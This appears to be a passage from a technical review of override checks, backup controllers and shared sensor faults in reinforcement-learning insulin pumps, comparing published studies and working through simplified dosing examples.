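subject to every predicted state being safe, and the last one being in a region where a known controller can keep the patient safe

The device delivers u₀ and repeats the search at the next reading. If that search fails, the device can follow the rest of the previous plan. Mehmood and colleagues describe an earlier method for vehicles that works this way. A four-hour insulin plan contains 48 doses, so the optimisation is larger than the one a barrier function needs, but the device has five minutes to complete it. A pacemaker would have only milliseconds.

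### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues designed Black-Box Simplex so that nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance. Each step works as follows:

1. The untrusted policy proposes an action.
2. The backup controller, also untrusted, extends the action into a full plan.
3. The check simulates the plan, or computes the full range of states it could lead to.
4. If the plan is permanently safe, the device stores it and carries out its first action. Otherwise, it continues with the plan it stored earlier.

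A plan is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits throughout the plan and would remain within them if the device then repeated the plan's last action forever. The device starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so it always has a safe plan to follow, even when the check on a new plan runs out of time.

In a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle, the check rejected the proposed plan ten times. Every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7. In another simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft crossed a circle under neural-network controllers that sometimes gave unsafe commands. The closest pair passed 1,500.5 feet apart, against a required minimum of 1,500. A margin this thin would not protect a patient, because a small forecasting error would be enough to cross the limit.

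Computing time is unlikely to be a serious obstacle in an insulin device. Computing the possible positions of seven robots under uncertainty took about two milliseconds on a laptop, and the aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Glucose changes far more slowly than an aircraft's position.

The methods treat the same proposal of 1.5 units quite differently:

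| Method | What the person in the example receives | Work at each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 2 units | 1.5 units | Two comparisons |
| Simplex | Nothing, and the pump suspends | One test of the next state |
| Shield with steps of 0.5 units | 1.0 unit | One table look-up |
| Barrier function with η = 0.5 | 0.7 units | A small optimisation |
| Predictive safety filter | 1.4 units | An optimisation over a whole plan |
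| Black-Box Simplex | The next dose in the stored plan | A simulation of a whole plan |

### The induction argument

Apart from the fixed limit, all these methods rely on some version of the argument that a patient who starts in the set of recoverable states, R, and receives only doses that lead back into R never reaches an unsafe state. In the full version, the check may accept a dose only if the next state is in R for every possible w, which is everything the device does not control, including changes in insulin sensitivity. The backup's dose must meet the same condition. By induction, the patient is then in R at every reading, even if the learned policy proposes random doses.

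Requiring the check to hold for every possibility in w can reduce the largest dose it allows. If the person in the example might have exercised, so that one unit could lower glucose by anything from 50 to 100 mg/dL, the check has to allow for 100. Suspending insulin for an hour then makes a difference of 80 mg/dL, and the largest acceptable dose falls from 1.4 units to 0.6. If the designers left exercise out of w and the person had exercised, a dose of 1.4 units would bring glucose below zero in the simplified model.

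The proof is valid, so any doubt about the device has to be about its premises:

- The designers have specified the harms correctly.
- The device knows the patient's state.
- The model covers everything the patient's body might do.
- The backup controller works from every state in R.
- Handing control from one controller to the other does no harm.
- Further learning and software updates leave all of this true.

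Engineers can examine the list of harms and the choice of backup on paper, before anyone wears the device.

### Are the harms specified correctly?

A small change in the definition of harm changes which doses the check allows. If the floor in the example were 54 mg/dL, the threshold for a serious low, the largest acceptable dose would be 1.72 units instead of 1.4. The check would then accept the proposed dose of 1.5 units, which has a predicted low of 65 mg/dL.

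Leaving out a harm can be worse. If low glucose is the only harm on the list, a device that suspends insulin indefinitely passes the check while its user develops ketoacidosis. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a check can satisfy their safety theorem by rejecting every new plan. They therefore also prove that the untrusted policy keeps control as long as its actions are recoverable and both the backup and the check are as good as possible.

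Adding high glucose to the list creates a conflict. Suppose the limits are 70 and 250 mg/dL, and glucose is at 240 and rising after an unannounced meal. Insulin delivered now will not act in time to keep glucose below 250, so no dose satisfies both limits. This state is outside R, and the proof no longer applies. The designers have to decide which limit the device may break and for how long. For insulin, the sensible order is to prevent severe lows first and then bring high glucose down over hours, but the check has to include that order explicitly.

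### Does the backup work?

Black-Box Simplex requires the last action of a plan to be safe even if the device repeats it indefinitely. In Mehmood and colleagues' examples, robots could coast apart in straight lines and aircraft could keep flying away from each other. An insulin pump has no equivalent action for a person with type 1 diabetes. Suspending the pump is safe only for a limited time, and a constant background rate is safe only while it suits the person. An afternoon of exercise can make that rate too high. A safety guarantee for the pump must therefore either cover a limited period or rely on a backup that keeps measuring glucose and adjusting insulin.

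A conventional insulin controller is not necessarily proven safe, even though it seems the obvious choice of backup. In Fox and colleagues' simulations without meal announcements, the PID controller had more catastrophic failures than the learned policy. To use that PID controller as a backup, engineers would have to identify the states from which it does keep patients safe and let the learned policy operate only within those states.

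### A check that forecasts glucose

In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built an insulin controller with a forecasting check and a fallback. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL method that limits how much the policy can change in each update. They also trained a second neural network to predict the next glucose reading, using data the policy generated.

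The check began operating once the network's typical error fell to 15 mg/dL. At each reading, it simulated 30 possible half-hour sequences of six doses and rejected any in which predicted glucose fell below 54 mg/dL. (Another passage in the paper gives the limits as 70 and 250 mg/dL.) The check then chose the remaining sequence with the highest reward and delivered its first dose. If it rejected all 30, a fallback adjusted the learned dose.

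Huang and colleagues call the forecasting step MPC, but the learned policy supplies the doses it evaluates, so no separate conventional controller proposes a treatment. The combination also fails to satisfy the induction argument in three ways.

The check forecasts only 30 minutes ahead, which is too short because insulin peaks one to two hours after delivery. For the person at 150 mg/dL with 1 unit on board, a further 3 units would eventually bring glucose below zero in the simplified model, even if the pump then suspended delivery. But if only a fifth of the 4 units had acted after half an hour, glucose would still be about 110 mg/dL and the check would accept the dose. A recoverability check would also test whether the patient could still be rescued at the end of the 30 minutes.

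The forecast may also be inaccurate, since each of the six predictions builds on the one before. If each step added an independent error of 15 mg/dL, the typical error after half an hour would be about 37 mg/dL, so the true value could easily be 40 mg/dL when the forecast is 70.

The fallback is the weakest part. It multiplies the learned dose by

c × (g / 112.517) × (g / previous g)²

where g is the present glucose, 112.517 mg/dL is the level that a standard risk index scores as zero risk, and c reduces doses at night. The fallback stops insulin completely only when g is already below 54.

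The fallback only rescales the policy's dose, so it cannot correct a large enough error by the policy. Suppose the check has rejected all 30 half-hours in the daytime because glucose has fallen from 130 to 120 mg/dL and is heading below 54. The multiplier is 0.91, so the patient still receives 91% of the learned dose. If glucose has instead fallen from 62 to 60 mg/dL, the multiplier is 0.50. Under the alternative limits, if glucose has risen from 230 to 240 mg/dL, the multiplier is 2.3, and the device more than doubles the dose the policy requested.

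Huang and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, using 400,000 five-minute steps, or about 3.8 years of simulated time. They then tested each controller on 100 simulated days. The basal-bolus baseline used a constant background insulin rate and a standard formula for meal doses.

| Results in Huang and colleagues | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
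|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, basal-bolus | 69.85% | 0.95% | 32.68% |
| Adults, learned policy alone | 69.97% | 1.43% | 28.60% |
| Adults, with check and fallback | 72.51% | 1.62% | 23.87% |
| Children, basal-bolus | 66.47% | 7.95% | 25.18% |
| Children, learned policy alone | 53.17% | 3.51% | 43.32% |
| Children, with check and fallback | 55.21% | 3.21% | 41.59% |

In adults, the check and fallback raised time in range by 2.54 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues report as statistically significant. Time below 70 rose slightly, and time below 54 hardly changed (0.11% without the check and 0.10% with it). The check and fallback therefore improved average control in adults, but there was no sign that they made adults safer from low glucose.

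Even the gain in time in range is uncertain, because the errors in the reported percentages are about as large as the gain. Each row should add up to 100%, but the adult figures total 98.0% for the combined controller and 103.5% for basal-bolus.

The comparison with basal-bolus treatment counts in the controller's favour in one respect, because basal-bolus received the carbohydrate content of each meal 20 minutes in advance and the learned controllers had no meal information. The study did not compare the learned controllers with PID or an ordinary model predictive controller. Such a comparison would show whether the learned policy is worth adding.

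In Huang and colleagues' results, children spent much less time below 70 mg/dL with the combined controller than with basal-bolus treatment, but far more time above 180, so the controller may simply have given them too little insulin. The lower time below 70 contradicts the paper's conclusion that basal-bolus treatment did better on every measure in children.

### A correction that reacts to the present reading

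The fallback formula comes from *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025). Zhao and colleagues apply it to every dose and stop insulin whenever glucose is below 80 mg/dL, a more cautious cut-off than Huang and colleagues' 54 mg/dL.

The correction does not forecast glucose or account for insulin on board. If glucose is steady at 150 mg/dL in the daytime, the multiplier is 1.33 whether the person has 1 unit on board or 3, so a proposed dose of 1.5 units becomes 2.0. In the worked example, where the largest acceptable dose is 1.4 units, this safety correction would lower the predicted low from 65 to 40 mg/dL.

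The policy with the correction still did better in simulation than a PID controller that received meal information. Across 30 virtual patients, median time in range was 87.45%, compared with 76.53% for the PID controller, and median time below range was 0.75%, compared with 2.87%. The largest dose in the tests was 0.52 units per three-minute step, so the policy itself was probably cautious. The study did not test the policy without the correction, so it is impossible to tell how much the correction contributed.

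Zhao and colleagues emphasise that no patient's glucose fell below 50 mg/dL and no treatment failed, and contrast this with the 0.07% failure rate in Fox and colleagues' study. But they ran only one ten-day test per patient, and a policy that failed in 0.07% of ten-day runs would have about a 98% chance of completing 30 such runs without a failure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof that the controller makes correct decisions.

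### Limits inside the learner

Another approach trains the policy to stay within the limits, so that overrides are needed less often. In July 2026, Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome and the Polytechnic University of Bari presented two versions in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*. The first used a constrained Markov decision process, which limits harm on average. The limits allowed glucose to be below 90 mg/dL at most 5% of the time and above 140 at most 20%, and capped insulin on board at 6 units by day and 3 at night. After each training episode, the program raised the penalty for any limit the policy had exceeded.

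The second version trained the policy with two barrier functions, one for the margin above 90 mg/dL and one for the margin below 140 mg/dL. Training penalised steps that broke the condition h(next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present), where h is the value of a barrier function. The paper describes this as ensuring safety at every step, but its mathematical bound is weaker because it holds on average and allows for errors in the one-step patient model. Both functions also use present glucose, which a new dose barely affects within the one-minute step.

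| Ten virtual adults in Baldisseri and colleagues | Between 90 and 140 | Below 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Yale hospital protocol | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| Learned policy without limits | 42.7% | 15.6% |
| Limits on average harm | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| Barrier functions | 40.1% | 3.6% |

Both versions greatly reduced time below 90 but also slightly reduced time in the target band. In the one virtual adult for whom the paper gives full results, time below 70 fell from 6.41% without limits to zero with either method. The Yale protocol is a weak comparison because hospitals designed it for intravenous insulin.

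The policies exceeded some of their limits. Under the limits on average harm, the ten adults spent 7.5% of the time below 90 mg/dL, against a limit of 5%. The adult with full results spent 45% of the time above 140 mg/dL, more than twice the permitted 20%. A penalty makes a dose of 1.5 units less likely but does not stop the pump from delivering one. The paper mentions a step that corrects individual doses while the device runs, but does not show how much this step contributes to the results. Training of this kind could make a separate override check intervene less often, but it cannot replace the check.

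### Pacemakers have exact rules

Engineers can write some pacemaker safety rules as limits on timing. According to *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), a pacemaker must at minimum pace at the set lower rate when the heart does not beat by itself, and never pace faster than the set upper rate. With a lower rate of 60 beats a minute and an upper rate of 120, a simplified shield would block any pulse within 0.5 seconds of the last beat and force one after 1 second. Between those times, the learned policy could choose whether to pace.

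This check does not need to predict how the patient's body will behave, because the device's own clock measures the time since the last detected beat and only three actions are possible at each tick: pace the upper chamber, pace the lower chamber or wait. Because the timing repeats in bounded cycles, engineers can write the rules in a restricted logic that lets a computer always decide whether a rule holds. The backup is also simple; Komp and colleagues note that the first battery-powered pacemaker used a metronome circuit.

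Their own study trained policies without a shield. They trained neural networks to recognise correct pacing from 11,000 simulated examples, then used the networks' outputs as the reward for RL. Tests on five heart-rhythm disorders and a healthy heart produced no incorrect or missing pulses. The tests represented less than three hours of operation, which is very little for an implant that works for years.

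Komp and colleagues' second result is more persuasive. They extracted the rule that each of the eight trained policies followed, and all eight were the same small state machine, a diagram with one permitted action in each state. A pacemaker designer then inspected it. Nobody could inspect a network that converts hours of glucose readings into a continuous dose in this way. Komp and colleagues still say that current RL methods cannot guarantee safe operation, and they refer readers to shielding. They cite earlier work by Dole and colleagues, who translated pacemaker requirements from formal logic into state machines and used those to train a policy.

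Komp and colleagues assumed that the device detects heartbeats accurately. If it mistakes muscle noise for a beat, a shield that enforces the timing rules perfectly can still withhold a pulse the heart needs.

### Is the check enough?

Hobbs and colleagues make the strongest case for relying on the check. Engineers can verify it without understanding the learned policy. The verification gets no harder as the policy becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when the policy changes. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, though they still want some confidence in the primary controller.

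One example is an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system worked even though nobody could have proved anything about the commands of the "primary controller", an unconscious human.

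The opposing view is that the check only moves the difficulty from showing that a neural network gives safe doses to showing that the model, the recoverable region and the backup are right for this patient. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment is difficult to obtain, although a shield needs only a simplified one. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. Mehmood and colleagues reply that the requirement is not an extra burden, because conventional control theory needs an accurate model too. That is fair for aircraft, because engineers have measured their dynamics in detail, but less convincing for a person whose response to insulin can change within an afternoon.

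Moving the difficulty is still useful because clinicians can estimate a correction factor from a patient's records, revise it, and argue about whether 50 is too low, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. The move removes most of the problem for a pacemaker's timing rules, but for insulin it makes the uncertainty about the body visible without reducing it.

A strict check can also remove the reason for adding the learned policy. Much of the benefit in Fox and colleagues' simulations came from giving insulin soon after an unannounced meal. Suppose the person at 150 mg/dL has just eaten 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs 6 units. If the check cannot confirm the meal, it allows only 1.4 units. When glucose reaches 200 mg/dL, with the same 1 unit on board, it allows 2.4. Insulin delivery then rises with the glucose reading, much as it would under a conventional controller. To permit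 the full dose earlier, the designers must base the check on the assumption that the meal is real. If the evidence for the meal comes from the learned policy, the guarantee then depends on that policy.

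## Errors that reach both components at once

An override check protects the patient only if it has the patient's true state and if its model covers what the patient's body might do. An afternoon of exercise can break the second condition. In the earlier example, glucose is 150 mg/dL with 1 unit of insulin on board, the learned policy proposes 1.5 units, and the check allows 1.4 because it assumes that each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. If exercise has raised the true correction factor to 70, the predicted low with the pump suspended for an hour is

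150 − 70 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 70 = 38 mg/dL

The check was correct under its own model, which predicted a low of 70. The learned policy had no information about the exercise either, so it proposed a dose that would have been even worse. With the true correction factor, the largest acceptable dose would have been 0.94 units.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats two safeguards at once. Suppose the learned policy proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions, and the check misses a dangerous dose once in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous dose reaches the patient once in a million decisions. But suppose a shared fault, such as a bad sensor, also misleads both parts once in 10,000 decisions:

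P(dangerous dose) = P(shared fault) + P(no shared fault) × P(policy fails) × P(check fails)

The result is about 101 in a million. Making the policy ten times safer would only bring it down to about 100.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin system that handles a fault in the policy well but does not remove faults that reach both components. The system runs on a phone and pairs a neural network with a PID controller. The network can exceed the PID controller's dosing by at most three hours' worth of background insulin. In simulations with 21 virtual patients, the researchers multiplied the network's doses by ten. Time in range fell from 88.44% to zero without the limit, and to 78.22% with it.

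The network and the PID controller use the same glucose readings and insulin record. Venugopalan and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the sensor, and their formal proofs cover sensor error only within the manufacturer's stated bounds. A larger error would give both controllers an inaccurate glucose reading.

The effect of a shared fault depends on its direction:

| Fault | Learned policy | Override check | Does suspending insulin help? |
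|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | Gives too much insulin | Allows too much | Yes, but nothing triggers it in time |
| Sensor reads too low | Gives too little | Suspends the pump | No, glucose rises further |
| Sensor lags behind falling glucose | Doses for an earlier, higher level | Allows too much | Yes, if it starts early enough |
| Readings stop | Has only old readings | Cannot test a new dose | For an hour or two |
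| Infusion set blocked | Orders insulin that never arrives | Counts insulin that never arrived | No |
| Unannounced meal | May detect it and dose early | Blocks much of the early dose | No |
| Unannounced exercise | Doses for normal sensitivity | Allows too much | Partly |
| Unrecorded insulin | Doses as if it were absent | Allows too much | Partly |

### Wrong, late and missing readings

If a sensor reads 30 mg/dL too high, a true glucose of 120 mg/dL appears as 150. The check then allows 1.4 units of insulin, but starting from the true glucose, the predicted low is 120 − 120 + 40 = 40 mg/dL. If the sensor instead shows 70 mg/dL when the true glucose is 250, the check suspends the pump, which is the safest action under its model, even though the patient needs insulin.

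Both faults have occurred in products on the market. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reported two injuries and no deaths from sensors that could read too high. Other FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors later read too low, and by 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with them, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The second fault affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*.

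The FDA warned that false low readings could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate, or to skip or delay insulin. An automated device that suspends insulin because of a false low reading makes the same error without anyone confirming the decision. The totals, however, are not a count of failures in automated pumps.

Sensor delay has a smaller effect but is always present. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor lags by ten minutes, a reading of 150 means glucose is really 130. A further 1.4 units of insulin then brings the predicted low to 50. Both components can correct for a known delay by following the trend, although this also amplifies sensor noise.

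When readings stop, the device should lower its dose limit as the last reading gets older. If the last reading was 150 mg/dL, taken 15 minutes ago, and glucose could have fallen by 2 mg/dL a minute, the check should use 120 mg/dL, which reduces the largest acceptable dose from 1.4 to 0.8 units. Interruptions are common. In 11 months of one person's use of GlucOS, 3.5% of control cycles failed, or about ten a day, mostly because communication with the pump failed.

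*Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Chang, Krish and Rahmati, 2024) tested sensor malfunctions on RL4BG, the controller that Fox and colleagues released with their study. The researchers simulated "denial of service", the worst-case sensor failure, and "subtle manipulations", errors that were harder to notice but lasted longer. Either could be accidental or deliberate. They concluded that such controllers may be vulnerable to abnormal readings. The updated version, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026), states more firmly that they are.

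Neither abstract gives a figure for the harm, so the size of the risk cannot be estimated from them. RL4BG also has no override check on its doses, so its vulnerability does not show how much a check would help. Chang and colleagues recommend training policies to withstand bad inputs, which could make the proposed doses safer, but a check using the same sensor would still calculate the wrong limit from a bad reading.

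### Insulin and exercise missing from the record

If the infusion set (the tubing and the small tube under the skin) is blocked, the pump may record insulin that never reached the patient. Suppose the record shows 3 units of insulin on board when there are none, and glucose is 250 mg/dL. The check allows 1.4 units instead of 4.4, and those 1.4 units do not reach the patient either. Neither controller can correct this, and suspending the pump does not help. Someone has to replace the set, and the record will still count the missing 3 units unless the user or the software removes them.

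Insulin missing from the record creates the opposite danger, low glucose. If someone injects 1 unit with a pen and does not enter it, the check still allows 1.4 units at 150 mg/dL, and glucose is predicted to fall to 20 mg/dL. A wrong meal entry can have the same result. If the check assumes that a 10-gram snack will raise glucose by 50 mg/dL, it allows 2.4 units. If the person then skips the snack, glucose is again predicted to fall to 20 mg/dL.

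Software can catch some of these errors. Venugopalan and colleagues give the example of pump software that sends a 3-unit command twice, so the patient receives 6 units. GlucOS compares every insulin command sent to the pump with the dose the controller ordered, and switches to manual control if they differ. The researchers tested this with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, and the system caught every added, dropped or altered command. However, GlucOS cannot detect insulin injected with a pen.

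GlucOS also tests for changes in the body by comparing the actual change in glucose with the change its formula predicts. If glucose is falling faster than predicted, but by less than 30 mg/dL an hour, the system raises its glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the difference is 30 or more, it stops insulin, and if that lasts for more than two hours, it tells the user to take over.

In 90 days of one user's data, the difference was at least 30 mg/dL per hour 9.0% of the time, or about two hours a day. Forty-nine episodes lasted at least half an hour, and the longest lasted 65 minutes. The user and the researchers reviewed the most recent week and attributed all five of its long episodes to exercise. The model was substantially wrong during this user's ordinary life, though one person's data cannot show how common such errors are.

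The same test would probably not protect the person in the dosing example. The exercise causes an extra fall of 2.4 × 20 = 48 mg/dL. If half of that came in a single hour, the difference would be 24 mg/dL, which is too small to stop insulin. Even if the test did stop the pump, that would not prevent the predicted low of 38 mg/dL, which already includes the effect of an hour of suspension. The test also misses a constant sensor error, because a sensor that always reads 40 mg/dL too high still shows the correct changes.

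### When the check learns from the policy's data

A check can use a learned predictor instead of a formula with a correction factor. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on data generated by their policy. Such a predictor is most accurate in situations the policy often encounters. If the policy has never given more than 1 unit after exercise, the data contain no example of what 2 units would do. Neither the policy nor the predictor has been trained on that dose, so if the policy proposes it by mistake, the predictor's estimate of its effect is also unreliable.

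Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem, covariate shift, in *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*. Small errors can carry a learned policy into states that its training data did not cover, where its behaviour becomes unpredictable. To counter this, they generated training examples in states the policy was likely to reach and labelled each with the dose chosen by an MPC controller that had full knowledge of the virtual patient. In a simulator, developers could easily train a check in a similar way, using doses the policy would not choose, but trying such doses in people would be dangerous.

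Choosing the dose with the best forecast makes prediction errors worse. Suppose 30 candidate doses are equally good, and their forecasts have independent errors with a typical size of 15 mg/dL. The dose with the best forecast will look better than it is by about 31 mg/dL on average.

In *GUIDE*, an April preprint, Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026) trained a separate glucose predictor for each of 25 adults on that person's sensor and pump records. They then used RL to train policies inside each predictor and tested them in the same predictor. Once an hour, GUIDE recommends a bolus, a snack or no action. It does not control a pump and has no override check.

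The best policy kept simulated glucose in range 85.49% of the time and below range 0.53% of the time. The researchers took the starting states from later records than those used to train the predictor, which is good practice, but the predictor still generated all the glucose values that followed. When actions were chosen at random, glucose was in range 61.75% of the time and below range only 5.88%, although each bolus could be 2 to 15 units. Random snacks and meals would offset some of that insulin, but 5.88% still seems low for random boluses of this size, so the predictor may understate the effect of insulin. If so, a check that used the same predictor would have the same error and could approve overdoses.

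A predictor trained on patient records can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose, because people often take their largest doses with their largest meals. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) note that developers typically choose glucose predictors for accuracy, and argue that the predictions should also make physiological sense.

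In *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built this requirement into the predictor, a Gaussian process that forecasts glucose along with a spread representing its uncertainty. The forecast must fall with more insulin and rise with more carbohydrate. The effect of insulin in the model has a straight-line part with slope a and a curved part whose slope is never steeper than B. Requiring a < −B makes the total slope negative at every dose.

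The method was tested on hospital records from 40 people with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2. Without the constraints, 67.8% of forecasts for type 1 and 59.4% for type 2 were physiologically sound, compared with nearly all forecasts when the constraints were applied. The constraints also reduced the average error in after-meal forecasts for type 2 from 41.3 to 34.2 mg/dL. In the examples shown, the unconstrained version tended to change insulin doses in the wrong direction. Patients did not receive the recommended doses in this analysis, and the method is for people who inject insulin by hand, so these results do not show that it can make a pump safer.

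The constraints ensure the right direction of the effect, but not the right size. Correction factors of 50 and 70 both satisfy them, so a check built on this predictor could still make the error in the exercise example. At a correction factor of 50, an error of 34.2 mg/dL equals about 0.7 units of insulin.

### Finding the error

A device could address the shared fault directly by using two independent glucose sensors and basing the check on the lower reading. If each sensor has a typical error of 15 mg/dL and the errors are independent, the lower reading will be about 8 mg/dL too low on average, which reduces the largest acceptable dose by about 0.17 units. If one sensor reads falsely low, this rule makes the under-dosing worse, so a large disagreement between the sensors should prompt a finger-prick test. Two sensors of the same model may also share a manufacturing fault, as in the recall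 of 3 million sensors.

A heart-rate or motion sensor may be more useful than a second glucose sensor for detecting exercise. Each false detection would reduce the insulin dose, because a check that assumed a correction factor of 70 would allow 0.94 units instead of 1.4. A ventilator is easier to cross-check because it can measure pressure and flow separately and compare them within one breath.

The user can also supply information that the device lacks. Venugopalan and colleagues alerted six students with type 1 diabetes when their glucose trend predicted a low within 15 minutes. Over two months, the average share of time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, though the study had no control group. The alerts depend on the same sensor as the controllers, but a person who gets one can test their blood glucose or eat something.

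Software can look for a faulty sensor without a second one. Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, use a Kalman filter, which predicts each reading from a model, and a statistical test of the prediction error. For a single reading, such a test raises an alarm when

(reading − prediction)² / expected variance > threshold

If the typical error is 10 mg/dL and the threshold is 10.8, the alarm sounds at an error of about 33 mg/dL. If errors are normally distributed, false alarms would occur about once in 1,000 readings, or every three to four days. An unannounced meal can also cause an error of 33 mg/dL, and Tosun and colleagues identify large unknown disturbances as a key difficulty. Raising the threshold to ignore meals also leaves larger sensor errors undetected. If the device suspends insulin at each alarm, it will sometimes do so just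 after a meal, when the person needs insulin most.

### Allowing for error in the dose

A state estimate with error bounds gives the check a range of possible patient states, and the check allows only a dose that is safe for all of them. Software makes the estimate by finding the state that best explains recent readings and doses. Chen and colleagues point out that the estimate's quality depends on the model and the measurements. Their simulations used sensor noise that averages to zero, so they did not test a sensor that consistently reads high. The error bounds have to account for that kind of sensor error separately.

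Conformal prediction sets the error bound from the predictor's past errors. The designer runs the predictor on data held out from training and finds the value q that about 90% of its errors did not exceed. The range from forecast − q to forecast + q should then contain the true value about 90% of the time, if future conditions resemble those in the data. The 90% is an average over all conditions, so if exercise takes up less than a tenth of the day, the range could miss the true value every time the person exercises and still meet the target.

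A Gaussian process can widen its predicted range when its inputs differ from its training data. But if exercise is not one of the inputs, the model cannot distinguish an afternoon of exercise from any other, so the range stays narrow.

A robust margin, like the earlier allowance for possible exercise, does not require past errors to be representative, because each dose is tested against the worst correction factor in a chosen range. The table compares several allowances for the person at 150 mg/dL with 1 unit of insulin on board. The 24 mg/dL allowance is half the width of the calibrated ranges that Zhang and colleagues reported under normal conditions.

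| What the check allows for | Largest dose | Predicted low if the true factor is 50 | Predicted low if the true factor is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.40 units | 70 mg/dL | 38 mg/dL |
| Reading up to 20 mg/dL too high | 1.00 units | 90 mg/dL | 66 mg/dL |
| Forecast up to 24 mg/dL too high | 0.92 units | 94 mg/dL | 72 mg/dL |
| Correction factor up to 70 | 0.94 units | 93 mg/dL | 70 mg/dL |
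| Correction factor up to 100 | 0.60 units | 110 mg/dL | 94 mg/dL |

On a day without exercise, the lowest predicted glucose is 40 mg/dL higher under the strictest rule than under the check with no allowance. Later doses can make up the difference, but after a meal they come late.

In Venugopalan and colleagues' simulations, limiting the neural network reduced time in range most in adolescents. Time in range fell from 93.49% to 92.88% in adults, from 86.6% to 85.42% in children, and from 85.23% to 82.38% in adolescents. The PID controller alone achieved 81.98% in adolescents, so the limit removed nearly all of the network's benefit in that group.

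Cai and colleagues' method also penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose. In simulations where background insulin was 10% too high, median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.3% with their method and 0.5% with a standard dose calculator, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average glucose was about 8 mg/dL higher with their method.

A check that combines different kinds of knowledge might give the same protection with less caution. *KnowSafe* (2023) combines safety rules with learned forecasts to predict harm and correct the dose. In simulation it successfully dealt with 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a method based only on data. However, the faults in that study affected the controller, and a faulty glucose sensor could feed wrong readings to both the rules and the forecasts.

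## Instability and conflict between controllers that are each sound alone

Switching between a device's two controllers can cause harm even if the readings are perfect and the model of the patient is accurate. The induction argument for override checks depends on the assumption that this switching is harmless. Mathematicians who study switched systems, whose rules change abruptly, have long known that two controllers can each work alone but fail when a device alternates between them.

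### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Let x and y be two quantities that should both be zero. At each step, controller A turns (x, y) into (4y, 0), and controller B turns it into (0, 4x). From a start at (0, 1), this happens:

| Step | A alone | B alone | A and B in turn | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
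| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 16) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (64, 0) | (8, 0) |

Either controller alone brings the state to zero within two steps from any starting point. When they alternate, the state quadruples at every step. Averaging the two controllers maps (x, y) to (2y, 2x), which doubles the state at every step. With weight w on one controller and 1 − w on the other, two steps multiply each quantity by 16w(1 − w), so the state shrinks only if one of them has more than about 93% of the weight.

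The instability arises because A raises the error from 1 to 4 before removing it, as the first step in the "A alone" column shows. B takes over halfway through and magnifies the quantity that A has just made large. Insulin control has a similar interval, because a correct dose takes hours to act. A tuner that changes settings only once a day is slow enough to mostly avoid this problem.

An override check would stop this runaway. Suppose A is the backup, B is the learned policy, and neither quantity may exceed 10. At (4, 0), B's action would lead to (0, 16), so the check blocks it and A brings the state to zero. But keeping the state within limits does not make it settle. With limits of 70 and 250 mg/dL, glucose could swing between 75 and 240 all day without a violation. A design that only averages the two doses has no such check.

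### Conditions that rule it out

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If the same V falls under both controllers, they can take turns in any order without destabilizing the system. If the example used 0.9 instead of 4, V = x² + y² would fall under both, since it would be at most 0.81y² after A acts and 0.81x² after B acts. With 4, no such V exists, because alternating the controllers drives the state ever further from zero.

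Shorten, Wirth and colleagues report in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that, for linear systems, a common Lyapunov function exists exactly when the system is stable under every order of switching. In systems that move in discrete steps, a proof of stability under arbitrary switching also covers weighted averaging, even if the weights change at every step.

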